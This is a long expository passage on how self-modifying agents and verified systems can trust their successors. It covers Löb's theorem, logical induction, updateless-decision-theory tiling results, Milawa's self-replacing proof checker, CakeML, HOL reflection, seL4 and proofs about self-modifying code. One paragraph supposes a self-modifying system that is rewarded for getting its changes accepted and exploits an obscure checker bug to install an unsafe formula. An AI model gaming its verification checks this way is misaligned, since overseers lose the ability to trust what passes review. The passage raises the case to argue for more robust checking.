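Most real decisions depend on probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, although he didn't prove that probabilistic agents would tile. An agent might assign a statement a probability of 99% after learning that its successor will assign the statement the same probability. This is a much weaker commitment than step 3, which treats the successor's conclusion as certainly true.

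But it is also less useful over a long series of rewrites, because errors can still accumulate, which is why MIRI wanted proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper included only a crude extension to probabilities and left open how a self-modifying agent should use them.

Probabilistic reasoning also has a self-reference problem. For example, a statement M could be true exactly when the agent gives M a probability below one half. M is then true if the agent gives it 10% and false if the agent gives it 90%. An agent that knew its own probabilities exactly could notice each mistake but couldn't correct it. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others proposed a way to reason about one's own probabilities without contradiction. Demski and colleagues note that this method is not computationally feasible.

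Scott Garrabrant and colleagues made more progress in 2016 with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no physical computer does. For instance, the billionth digit of π is fixed, but a computer that hasn't calculated it can only estimate the chance that it is 7.

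The traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept even though together they are certain to lose money. As Demski and colleagues explain, the argument is unfair when the bookmaker's only advantage is having done more calculation. Logical induction requires only that a reasoner not be *easy* to exploit. It treats probabilities as market prices, which the reasoner revises as it thinks longer. These prices must not let any trader with an efficient strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

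If prices meet this condition, they settle close to one half on statements like M that are constructed afresh for each day's price. A logical inductor also learns, roughly, to trust its own later prices, a kind of self-trust that a deterministic logic can't have. However, its early prices can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. Logical induction is a theory of belief, so an agent that uses it still needs a rule for choosing actions.

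### The 2025 results for agents that maximize expected utility

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport dropped proof from the agent's decision rule. Their agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and it may be able to fix in advance what it will do in some later situation. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it has no preference for interfering in this way.

Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). But once the agent sees heads, paying is a pure loss, so according to the two best-known theories of rational choice, the agent should refuse. An agent that follows either theory therefore doesn't trust its later self to pay, and would like to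 bind that self in advance.

The results therefore concern updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in, so it pays the $10. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, specifying an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues easily prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so it has no later decision to trust.

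In Dai's original version, the agent chooses one action at a time and may be unsure what it will do elsewhere, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button on each of two turns. It knows which turn it is on, but its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability p to its other choice being red, pressing green is worth 10 × (1 − p) dollars and pressing red is worth 5 × p dollars, so it will press red whenever p is above two thirds. Pressing red twice earns less than pressing green twice, so this agent could profit from rewiring itself.

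The main theorem rules out such cases by assumption. It has five assumptions:

- Fairness: a self-modification is worth exactly as much as an ordinary action that looks the same from outside, if the agent would later have done the forced action anyway.
- Limited self-modification: each modification fixes one action in one other situation, and that action can't be a further self-modification.
- Faith in the later choice: the agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it could have specified now.
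- Coordination: the later choice that looks best by itself is also the one that fits best with the agent's best action now.
- Self-knowledge: the agent knows the rule by which it makes decisions, though not which actions will result.

In the heater example, the morning controller considers fixing the evening setting at 75 watts. Fairness makes this worth the same as pretending to fix it when the evening controller would have chosen 75 watts anyway. That can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and an evening setting. The morning controller knows, by coordination and self-knowledge, that the evening controller will look for the setting that belongs to this combination. Faith in the later choice then implies that leaving the evening controller alone is worth at least as much as fixing the setting.

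The theorem satisfies the Vingean principle because the morning controller doesn't have to know what the evening controller will do. But Demski and colleagues say the assumption of faith nearly violates the principle. They compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Their proof also relies on an agent that can calculate expectations about its own expectations, and they describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

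The limit on self-modification is more serious for a system that rewrites itself repeatedly, because it excludes changes that lead to further changes, and a chain of successors consists of such changes. Demski and colleagues think they can relax the limit considerably, though they expect some limits to remain.

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked when an agent can approve a better successor, whereas the 2025 theorem gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to want a different one. Real programs often benefit from rewriting because faster code leaves more time for everything else. The 2025 model leaves out this benefit because modifications can only change which actions the agent takes. Demski and colleagues even give the example that a fair problem wouldn't punish an agent for being written in C++ instead of Python. The theorem assumes problems are fair in this sense, so it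 can't favour one language over another.

### Later work on learned trust

Demski and colleagues want to replace their idealized agent with one that has limited time to think, starting from logical induction. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory produced no tiling theorem. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later paper, instead replaces faith in the later choice with an error that the agent reduces through experience. The paper has no named author or date, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025.

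The paper first shows that if the agent misjudges its later choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns what each combination of actions is worth. Under further conditions, the average error tends to zero, and so does the average apparent advantage of self-modification.

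One such condition is that the agent's choice in one situation reveals nothing about its choice in another. To avoid assuming this, the paper considers an agent that commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. It doesn't have to try irreversible self-modifications, since it can learn from ordinary actions with the same effects.

An average mistake rate that tends to zero is a weak guarantee when one mistake can be fatal. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in every round whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). After a million rounds it has made 1,000 mistakes, a rate of 0.1%, and the rate keeps falling even though the number of mistakes grows without limit. In the heater example, an agent committed to trying everything would have to try 120 watts, which might destroy the wiring the first time.

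Demski's more recent work is about trust between people and AI systems. In *Abram Demski*, a project description from MATS, a mentoring programme for new researchers, one logical inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy and another the progress of AI. The aim is to work out when one should trust the other. In this version, the agents update on what they learn in the usual way, without the commitments of updateless decision theory.

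## Theorem provers that reason about their own replacements (Milawa and HOL)

By Löb's theorem, an agent that acts on proofs cannot prove, in its own logic, that everything an equally strong successor proves is true. The theorem prover Milawa still replaces its own proof checker ten times, each time after checking a proof about the replacement. Jared Davis described Milawa in his doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009).

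The project began because powerful provers are hard to trust. A checker that accepts only tiny steps is easy to trust, but the proofs it needs are enormous. ACL2 takes much larger steps, such as simplifying a whole formula with a library of rules, but it leaves no detailed proof to check afterwards, so its users have to trust the code that takes the steps. Davis lists 17 releases of ACL2 between October 1998 and September 2009 that fixed errors in its reasoning, some in parts as basic as arithmetic. Provers in the HOL family avoid having to trust such code by breaking each large step into small ones that the kernel checks, but this takes time. Davis wanted to prove once, in advance, that the large steps were safe.

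### Small steps and larger ones

Milawa's kernel has 1,700 lines of Lisp, according to Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. The first 800 lines are the original proof checker, called Level 1, which knows only the most primitive rules. One rule allows a proof to state "not A, or A" for any statement A. Another, called cut, goes from "A or B" and "not A, or C" to "B or C". With these rules, turning "A or B" around looks like this:

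1. A or B (already proved).
2. Not A, or A (by the first rule).
3. B or A (by cut, with A in place of C).

The Level 2 checker accepts the change from "A or B" to "B or A" as a single step. It has 26 new rules like this one. Another regroups "(A or B) or C" as "A or (B or C)", which takes eight steps in Level 1.

### One switch, in order

Replacing Level 1 with Level 2 involves the following steps:

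1. The user defines the new checker as a function in Milawa's logic and proves that it always finishes. The kernel gives the same definition to the Lisp system, which compiles it into a program.
2. The user states the *fidelity claim*: whenever the new checker accepts a proof, there is a proof of the same formula that Level 1 would accept.
3. The user submits a proof of this claim, and the current checker checks it.
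4. The user enters the command "switch". The kernel confirms that it has accepted the fidelity claim as a theorem and that the new checker takes the same four inputs as the old one. Otherwise it stops with an error.
5. The kernel changes the entry in its records that names the current checker. From then on, the new function checks every proof.

To prove the fidelity claim, Davis wrote a function for each new rule that builds the corresponding Level 1 steps. The function for "A or B" takes a proof of that statement and adds lines 2 and 3 above. He proved that each function always produces steps that Level 1 accepts and that end in the right formula. These functions could therefore expand any Level 2 proof, rule by rule, into a Level 1 proof.

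It is enough to have proved that the longer proof exists, so nobody has to carry out the expansion. J Strother Moore, who supervised the dissertation, explains this in a talk abstract titled *Milawa*.

Milawa's kernel would not install a checker that skips a step and so accepts a bad proof that 8 × (20 − t) never exceeds 100. That statement is false, so if the logic is sound, it has no Level 1 proof. The fidelity claim is therefore also false and can't be proved. But the kernel would install a checker that rejects everything, which Davis and Myreen call "perfectly safe, though not useful". The heater controller that always returns 0 likewise passes its test.

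### Why Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the switch

Write □S for "Level 1 has a proof of S". Löb's theorem restricts only claims of the form □S → S, and the fidelity claim has a different form:

the new checker accepts a proof of S → □S

The fidelity claim ends in □S, so it is about which proofs exist and leaves open whether S is true. If the new checker is an exact copy of Level 1, the claim is trivial, because any proof that the copy accepts is already a Level 1 proof. But Level 1's logic still can't prove that everything the copy accepts is true.

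Milawa needs a rule for getting from "S has a proof" to S, because after a switch the kernel adds S to its list of theorems without checking a Level 1 proof. Milawa's programmers built this rule into the kernel, and its logic never derives it. No command lets a user change the rule, since a switch replaces the checker but not the part of the kernel that carries out switches.

This rule is weaker than the axiom □S → S. The axiom would let a proof *assume* that S is provable and then use S, as in line 7 of Löb's argument. The kernel's rule applies only once the system has shown that S has a proof. If the logic is sound, that proof really exists, and the rule adds nothing that Level 1 couldn't have proved. If the logic were consistent but unsound, it might prove a false fidelity claim, and the new checker could then accept formulas with no Level 1 proof. People therefore must be convinced that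 the logic is sound before they can trust a switch. Davis gave a written argument for its soundness, intended for human readers.

Milawa's method lets engineers replace a checker, but it doesn't solve Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem. Their agent has to prove that an action achieves its goal, and a fidelity claim about its successor's checker would give it only a proof that such a proof exists. A designer could build the agent to act on this weaker result, as the kernel does. The agent would then act correctly if its logic were sound, but its own reasoning would not justify acting this way.

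### Faster but no stronger

Milawa has 11 levels. Levels 2 and 3 add rules for logic and equality, and the next few lay the groundwork for splitting a problem into cases and then add it. Levels 8 to 10 add rewriting, which simplifies formulas using theorems that Milawa has already proved. At Level 11, a single step can apply a series of these methods, so the checker has become a theorem prover.

All 11 levels can in principle prove the same theorems. Each level accepts the steps of the levels below it, so moving up a level loses no theorems, unlike in the tower of logics, where each successor could prove less than its builder. Milawa's switch can't move a system to a stronger logic, such as one with a new axiom.

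In practice the levels differ greatly. The table shows the size of one proof at several levels, and how long it took to build and check. The proof shows that Level 1 could prove any result given by Milawa's shortcut for calculating values, such as 120 for the factorial of 5. Sizes are in millions of conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its lists.

| Level | Size | Time to build | Time to check |
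|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ran out of memory | – | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 1.7 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,117 | 38 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 7 | 222 | 13 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 9 | 129 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 8 seconds | 3 minutes |

Proof size is also the reason there are so many levels. A proof of Level 11's fidelity was too big to construct in Level 1 or Level 2, so Davis chose intermediate checkers whose fidelity the level below could feasibly prove. Even the first switch needed 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems, about 80% of them from general libraries, and its proofs take up 1.7 gigabytes. The complete series has 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems, and takes up 8.4 gigabytes.

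Davis used the finished prover to find the fidelity proofs for all the levels, including its own. He compared using a prover to verify itself to asking someone "Do you ever lie?", so he did not rely on a proof until he had translated it into the steps of the level below and that level had checked it. Level 1 checked the proof about Level 2, Level 2 checked the proof about Level 3, and so on. The prover therefore did not need to be verified before it found the proofs.

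He ran the final check on four computers with several Lisp systems. Some runs crashed or ran out of memory, and the others took between 19 hours and 13 days. None of them rejected a proof.

Milawa checks its own replacements, but Davis designed every level. He first worked out the whole argument in ACL2, which he used only for drafting. The main programming and proving took him about two and a half years.

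### What the small Lisp contributed

Milawa's logic is also a small programming language, a Lisp without side effects, so the function in the fidelity claim is almost the same as the program that the kernel later runs. If the language were less closely connected to the logic, someone would have to prove separately that the program computes the function. Without that proof, the fidelity claim would apply only to the function and not to the program.

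HOL provers have kernels written in ML, a functional language with strict types. Theorems have their own type, and the compiler allows only the kernel's functions to create values of that type. This protects very well against bugs in the rest of the prover. But the procedures that find proofs are ML programs, which lie outside the logic, so the prover can't directly prove anything about them. Davis could prove things about his proof-building functions because they were functions in Milawa's logic.

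Milawa's untyped Lisp also keeps the rules short. Every basic operation gives an answer for every input, and the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtraction stops at zero, so the heater formula would give 0 watts instead of −25 at 25 degrees, and Milawa couldn't represent thermometer readings below zero either. This simplicity makes Milawa slower. Davis lists arrays, parallel computation and the processor's own fast arithmetic among the features he gave up.

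Side effects made even this small program harder to verify. The original kernel kept its lists of axioms and definitions in global variables. Davis and Myreen rewrote it so that each function receives these lists and returns new versions, much like the heater's memory in the earlier example. This supports part of Helm's case for functional languages. But Davis and Myreen couldn't remove every side effect, because a prover that installs new checkers has to compile new functions while it is running.

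### From the logic down to the machine code

In 2009, anyone who used Milawa still had to trust its logic, its kernel and a Common Lisp system. The Lisp system was by far the largest of these, since the source code of such systems runs to tens of megabytes. Davis and Myreen replaced that trust with proofs in HOL4, another member of the HOL family. They proved that:

- Milawa's logic is sound.
- The kernel's code follows the logic, including when it switches checkers.
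- Jitawa, a new Lisp system that Myreen and Davis built for Milawa, runs the kernel correctly.

Second, they showed that the current checker, whichever it is, accepts only formulas that Milawa's logic can prove. This holds for Level 1, and the kernel's conditions for a switch ensure that it holds for every replacement. Together, the two results imply that everything Milawa accepts is true. Milawa couldn't have proved this about itself, but HOL4 could prove it about Milawa because HOL4's logic is stronger, just as A₂ could approve A₁ in the tower.

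Jitawa consists of about 8,200 machine instructions. Myreen first proved that short sequences of instructions carry out basic Lisp operations, such as taking the first item of a list. A tool then combined these sequences into longer routines and produced a proof for each routine. The routines include a compiler, because the code of a new checker doesn't exist until the user defines it.

The final theorem is that, whatever the input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or finishes having printed only true theorems. A program that always stopped with an error would also meet this condition, so Davis and Myreen ran the complete series of switches on Jitawa to show that it could finish them. The run took five days, about eight times as long as on a fast ordinary Lisp system.

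The trusted base still includes HOL4 and the computer that ran it, the processor model, the operating system, 200 lines of C that start Jitawa, and the definitions that give Milawa's formulas their meaning. Building and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. Davis and Myreen expected a mainstream prover to be considerably harder to verify, partly because ACL2's kernel is much larger and bears little resemblance to its logic.

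### How much errors in a checker matter

The HOL4 proof uncovered two mistakes in Milawa's kernel. One was a harmless omission from a table, and the other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists. Davis and Myreen saw no way to prove something false with either. But many careful people had read the short, deliberately simple kernel without catching them, and both had appeared in print in the dissertation, so reading is evidently a weak way to establish that even a small checker is correct.

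Davis and Myreen nevertheless warn against obsessing over such errors, arguing that a well-tested prover with a few obscure bugs is probably still much more reliable than a person checking long proofs by hand. This is reasonable when the people who write the proofs want them to be right. But a self-modifying system that is rewarded for getting its changes accepted would benefit from any "proof" that passes the checker, and an obscure bug might be the quickest way to get the uncapped heater formula installed. ACL2's record suggests that a large prover with many features will contain such bugs for years. For this use, a small kernel or a second, independently written checker is worth the extra effort.

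### CakeML, a compiler that compiles itself

A proof about source code is of little use if the compiler makes a mistake. If a compiler dropped the cap from min(100, 5 × (20 − t)), the heater would get 120 watts at −4 degrees, although the proof would still be valid. Reading the compiler's source may not reveal the problem. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserts harmful code into the programs it compiles, including new versions of itself. The code survives in the compiler even though it no longer appears in any source file.

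Ramana Kumar, Magnus Myreen and colleagues dealt with this problem in CakeML, a functional language based on ML whose compiler they verified in HOL4. They produced the working compiler in four stages:

1. They wrote the compiler as a function in HOL4's logic and proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes.
2. A tool translated this function into a CakeML program and proved that the program computes the same function.
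3. HOL4 applied the function to the source of that program, working out the answer by logical steps. The result was a theorem stating exactly which machine code comes out.
4. Combining these theorems proved that this machine code is itself a correct compiler.

No other compiler translates the code, so a compiler like Thompson's would have no opportunity to tamper with it. HOL4 itself runs on an ordinary ML system, which some other compiler produced, but a flaw there could do damage only by making HOL4 accept a false theorem about CakeML. That seems much less likely than a mistake in ordinary compilation.

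CakeML compiles itself, but it doesn't verify other compilers. If somebody wrote a faster version, people would have to prove it correct in HOL4 before using it. With a compiler like this, the self-modifying heater could prove each new formula safe in source code, and the compiler's correctness theorem would extend each result to the machine code without another proof.

The CakeML researchers also wanted to prove the whole of HOL Light sound, as Davis and Myreen had done for Milawa. In 2015 they had verified only the kernel. Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues completed the proof in 2022 with Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML.

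### Getting from "provable" to "true" in HOL

A prover based on higher-order logic faces the same limit as Milawa when it reasons about its own logic. John Harrison came as close to this limit as he could with HOL Light. Davis and Myreen report that he used HOL with an extra axiom to prove that ordinary HOL is consistent, and used ordinary HOL to prove that a version with one axiom removed is consistent. Both proofs use a stronger logic to reason about a weaker one, as the tower's proofs do.

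Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote MIRI's technical agenda, worked with Kumar to turn this kind of result into something a self-replacing system could use. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, implemented a principle in HOL4 that leads from "this formula is provable" to the formula itself. They distinguished an outer HOL, in which the user works, from an inner HOL, which is a description of HOL's formulas and proofs inside the outer one. The principle has two parts:

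- A soundness theorem from earlier work states that a formula provable in the inner HOL is true in every model, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies the inner logic's axioms.
- A formal correspondence connects the objects in one particular model with their counterparts in the outer HOL.

Suppose the inner HOL has a proof that power(t) ≤ 100. By the soundness theorem, the inequality holds in every model. But in some models, "power" might stand for a function unrelated to the heater. The correspondence supplies a model in which "power", "≤" and "100" mean what they mean outside the inner HOL, so the user can conclude that the real formula respects the limit.

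Constructing this model requires an assumption that HOL can't prove. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the standard axioms of set theory can't prove there is one. Earlier work on HOL's soundness had needed an assumption in a less familiar form, which Fallenstein and Kumar reduced to one that set theorists already knew. They described some assumption of this kind as unavoidable. Milawa's fidelity claims don't need one, because they establish only that a proof exists.

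The basic principle helps an agent that assumes a large cardinal trust a successor that doesn't. If the successor needs the same assumption, the agent needs a second, larger cardinal, so each successor must again have a weaker assumption than its predecessor, as in the tower of logics. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore extended the principle to support *model polymorphism*, which is related to the method that used κ. This version assumes an endless series of large cardinals. A proof must work for any suitable model, whatever its size, rather than for one fixed model. Each generation can then interpret its successor's proofs in a smaller model than its own, while both use the same general theory.

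This work supplied a way to reason about successors, but not a program that replaces itself. To build one, somebody would still have to write an agent that proposes successors and finds the proofs, and verify that its running code follows the theory. The agent's designers would also have to assume that the large cardinals exist, since the agent couldn't prove it.

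## Verified C and machine code that changes while it runs

Milawa and CakeML belong to the functional tradition, but people write operating systems mostly in C. Helm had languages like C in mind when he claimed that side effects prevent machines from checking programs efficiently. An operating-system kernel is a hard test of his claim because it mostly works by changing stored values. A kernel also has unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake can undermine every other program on the computer.

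### seL4, a verified kernel in C

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification. The kernel, seL4, has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The proof is in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant from the same family as HOL4 and HOL Light.

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any task that is ready or leave the processor idle. An executable model in Haskell specifies how the scheduler chooses, by going through queues of tasks in order of priority. The C code implements the same method using pointers and arrays.

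A proof then connects each level to the one above:

1. Define which states of the lower level correspond to which states of the upper level. For example, a chain of pointers in the C program's memory may correspond to a plain list in the Haskell model.
2. Show that if the two levels are in corresponding states, every step the lower level can take has a matching step at the upper level, after which the states correspond again.
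3. Conclude that the lower level never does anything the upper level rules out, however long it runs.

This relation is called refinement. The capped heater formula refines "any power up to 100 watts" in the same sense. The proof implies that seL4 never crashes, loops forever or follows an invalid pointer, and that no program can take it over by sending it malformed requests.

All this depends on Klein and colleagues' assumptions that the C compiler, the assembly code and the processor were correct, and that the kernel managed the processor's caches properly. They also did not verify the 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel. They acknowledged that a proof of this kind does not remove bugs in the specification, though the specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are in the same notation.

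The proof is much longer than the program:

| Level | Original code | In Isabelle | Proof connecting it to the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | – | 4,900 lines | – |
| Haskell model | 5,700 lines | 13,000 lines | 110,000 lines |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 15,000 lines | 55,000 lines |

The proof, with its libraries, is 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, including 9 for general tools and libraries, while designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take 6 person-years.

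Helm's claim doesn't distinguish between checking a proof and finding one. Isabelle checked the finished proof about seL4's C code without human help, but people took years to find that proof. If "efficiently check" means checking a finished proof, the claim is false. If it means proving an ordinary C program correct without human help, seL4 doesn't refute the claim, but no machine could do that for a Haskell program of seL4's size either.

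Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification exposed another 144. Many were typos that could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Later work has removed some of the assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes a proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, and a proof that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what. According to *L4.Verified*, an archive page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proofs have since grown to cover system start-up, several kinds of processor (including Intel's 64-bit chips) and many new kernel features.

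### What side effects cost the seL4 team

Klein and colleagues wrote that their method could handle global variables and side effects, but that these could make proofs take much more effort. A global variable usually needs an invariant. For example, if the kernel keeps its waiting tasks in a list linked in both directions, every backward link must point to the right place. The team had to prove that no code in the kernel could break the list, even code unrelated to scheduling. The heater's shared limit needed the same kind of proof. seL4 required more than 150 invariants, and proving them took about 80% of the effort of connecting the Haskell model to the abstract specification.

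The Haskell model helped because side effects in Haskell are explicit, so the designers noticed them early and could simplify them. The model still needed invariants because it describes a machine whose memory changes, and most of the work on invariants was about the model. Once the team had proved the hard properties there, they could show that the C code matched the model without proving any invariants about the C code itself. That stage took less than 3 person-years, compared with 8 for the first stage.

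Even apart from the proof, writing the kernel twice seems to have saved time. Both versions together took 2.2 person-years, compared with about 6 for Pistachio, an earlier kernel of the same family.

The team also gave up some features of C. Programmers could not take the address of a local variable, call a function through a pointer or use "goto". Where the order of function calls might matter, Isabelle had to prove that the functions had no side effects. This restricted C was still fast. Sending a message between programs took 224 processor cycles in an optimized version that the 2009 proof didn't yet cover, while a comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code took 206.

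### The price of a change

For a system that rewrites itself, the effort of proving each new version matters more than that of the first proof, and Klein and colleagues recorded some examples.

Small local changes, such as optimizations, took little effort to verify again, roughly in proportion to their size. A new operation that combined several existing ones took a day to design and program, and less than a week to prove. Adding interrupts and a new way of organizing memory took several months of programming and between 1.5 and 2 person-years of proof, largely because the new code introduced invariants that every operation in the kernel had to preserve.

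In the most revealing change, the team added a permission that a program could use once to answer a message, after which the kernel deleted it. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but proving it took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort, because older proofs had relied on the kernel creating and deleting permissions only under tightly controlled conditions.

The work needed to verify a rewrite therefore depends on how many existing proofs must be redone, and changing a few lines can affect many of them. Replacing 5 with 8 in the heater formula means redoing one proof, while letting other routines change the limit of 100 means redoing every proof that used that limit. A self-modifying system could reduce this work by preferring rewrites that affect few proofs, but it might then never reach a better design that requires different invariants.

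seL4 also suggests a way to avoid many of these proofs. Its proof allows the programs that run on the kernel to do anything at all, so they can be faulty or malicious, and they can rewrite themselves. Suppose a designer puts the cap of 100 watts in a small verified program and gives only that program access to the heater. The controller runs separately and sends requests for power. It can then replace its formula as often as it likes, without a proof, and the kernel will stop it from reaching the heater directly. The designer still has to set up the access rights correctly. The arrangement also has the same limit as a verified top layer, since it can enforce the cap but not a rule that depends on an unverified smoke detector.

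### When an instruction overwrites another

The kernel's proof is about a fixed program text, as most proofs about programs are. The usual framework is Hoare logic, which consists of statements of the form

{P} c {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} c {Q} means that if condition P is true before the code c runs, Q is true afterwards. P and Q describe the program's data, and c is fixed. But boot loaders, some methods of encrypting programs and many fast language implementations change instructions in memory as they run.

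Here is a simplified example, on a machine whose memory consists of numbered cells:

| Cell | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | copy cell 9 into cell 2 |
| 2 | set the power to 50 |
| 3 | stop |
| 9 | set the power to 80 |

The first instruction replaces the second, so the heater gets 80 watts. Anyone who treats the instructions as fixed will wrongly conclude that it gets 50. If cell 9 contained "set the power to 120", the same reasoning would produce an apparently valid proof that the wiring is safe, but the wiring would overheat.

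In 2007 Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg at Yale developed a logic that avoids this mistake by treating code as ordinary data. The conditions now describe the instructions in memory along with everything else:

| Moment | Condition |
|---|---|
| Before cell 1 runs | Cell 1 contains the copy instruction, and cell 9 contains "set the power to 80" |
| Before cell 2 runs | Cell 2 contains "set the power to 80" |
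| Before cell 3 runs | Cell 3 contains "stop", and the power is 80 |

The first condition doesn't mention cell 2, because its old contents never run. If cell 9 contains 120, the second condition has to change to match, and nobody can prove that the power is at most 100.

A program may also reach the same cell at different times with different instructions in it. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg allowed several possible blocks of code at one address, and required one of them to be there whenever the processor reaches it. For cell 2, the blocks could be "set the power to 50" and "set the power to 80". The verifier proves that each is safe and that nothing puts another instruction there.

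A condition that had to describe the whole memory would be far too long to use. Cai, Shao and Vaynberg therefore built on separation logic, which has a symbol ∗ for joining two conditions about separate parts of memory. If {P} c {Q} is true, then so is {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R}, where R describes memory that c doesn't use. In the heater example, a proof about cells 1, 2, 3 and 9 remains valid when somebody loads a defrosting routine into cells 20 to 30, provided the routine is proved to keep to its own cells. A stray write in C breaks that condition, so the proof about the other cells may no longer hold.

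They proved their logic sound in Coq and used it on small programs for two real processor types. Myreen pointed out in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* that their results cover only what is true if a program finishes, and don't establish that it will. None of the examples was a complete system for generating code.

Later tools have made such proofs more automatic, but nearly twenty years after the Yale paper they were evidently still a specialist subject. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes an analyser, itself proved correct in Coq, that extracts facts about memory safety from binary programs. Its developers ran it on several of the Yale examples. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) extends a Rocq-based tool for analysing machine code to cover programs that change parts of their own instructions. The student poster gives a full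 proof for a toy program but only a sketch for a realistic hot patcher, a program that repairs other software while it runs.

### Proving a code generator once

A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code while the program is running, so nobody can verify each piece of that code in advance. In 2010 Myreen instead used HOL4 to verify a compiler of this kind, proving one theorem that covers all the code it generates.

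His input language has eight instructions for working with a stack of numbers, such as "swap", which exchanges the top two. Each of them always becomes the same pattern of machine instructions, apart from details such as addresses. The proof relies on an invariant J that links the state of the original program to the state of the processor. It requires that the right numbers are on the stack, that the translated program is in memory, and that the processor has reached the corresponding point in it. Myreen proved that whenever one instruction takes the original program from state s to state t,

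{J(s)} ∅ {J(t)}

The empty set ∅ appears where the code usually goes because J already describes the code as part of memory. The proof has eight cases, one for each instruction. Applying the result repeatedly covers a complete run of any program. Myreen also proved that the code generator, given any program in the language and enough memory, produces an initial state that satisfies J. The final theorem applies to every program that stops.

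He then built a second version that translates each part of a program only when the program first reaches it. A jump to an untranslated part starts as five bytes that call the code generator. The generator translates that part and overwrites the five bytes with a direct jump to the new code, so the generated code calls a routine that modifies it.

The invariant for this version allows two possibilities at each such point:

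- a call to the generator that identifies the instruction the program needs next
- a direct jump to the address where, according to the generator's table, the translation of that instruction begins

The old five bytes and the new ones both take the program to the right place, so J is true before and after the change. The first version took 1,231 lines of proof and the second took 2,550, so self-modification roughly doubled the proof specific to this compiler. Another 8,182 lines, including most of the processor model, came from earlier projects.

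Myreen also had to model the processor's instruction cache, which Cai, Shao and Vaynberg had left out. The cache holds copies of recent instructions, so after a program overwrites an instruction, the processor may go on running the old one. If the heater controller replaces "set the power to 120" with "set the power to 80" when the room gets warmer, the heater might still get 120 watts for a while. Myreen's model lets the cache refresh at any moment, but assumes that only one kind of jump is certain to clear it. New code counts as safe to run only after such a jump. Intel's manual was ambiguous on this point, which shows how a proof can depend on knowing exactly what the hardware does.

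The theorem guarantees only a faithful translation, so somebody still has to prove the heater's limit for the original program.

Verified compilers of this kind have since come closer to practical use. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie, 2023) reuses the proofs of the C compiler CompCert for code that a program generates as it runs. *Icarus*, by Smith, Sharma and colleagues, presents a framework that automatically verifies that a web browser's just-in-time compiler is safe, then converts it to C++ for use in the browser. Mistakes in these compilers can let an attacker defeat the protections of JavaScript. The verification can be automatic partly because safety is a weaker requirement than fully correct translation.

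### Code that arrives with its own proof

Necula and Lee took another approach, in which each network filter carried a proof that it respected a published safety policy. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes the general method for any program that an untrusted supplier sends to a receiver.

The receiver must make sure that the proof is about the code that arrived. It therefore uses that code to compute a logical statement, the verification condition, which is true only if the code complies. The supplier must have proved this exact statement.

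Suppose that register r contains the result of some new heater formula, and that the code continues like this:

1. If r is at most 100, go to line 3.
2. Set r to 100.
3. Return r.

The receiver works backwards from the policy. Line 3 requires r ≤ 100. Before line 2, which sets r to 100, the requirement becomes 100 ≤ 100. Line 1 may lead to either of them, so the complete condition is

(r ≤ 100 → r ≤ 100) and (r > 100 → 100 ≤ 100)

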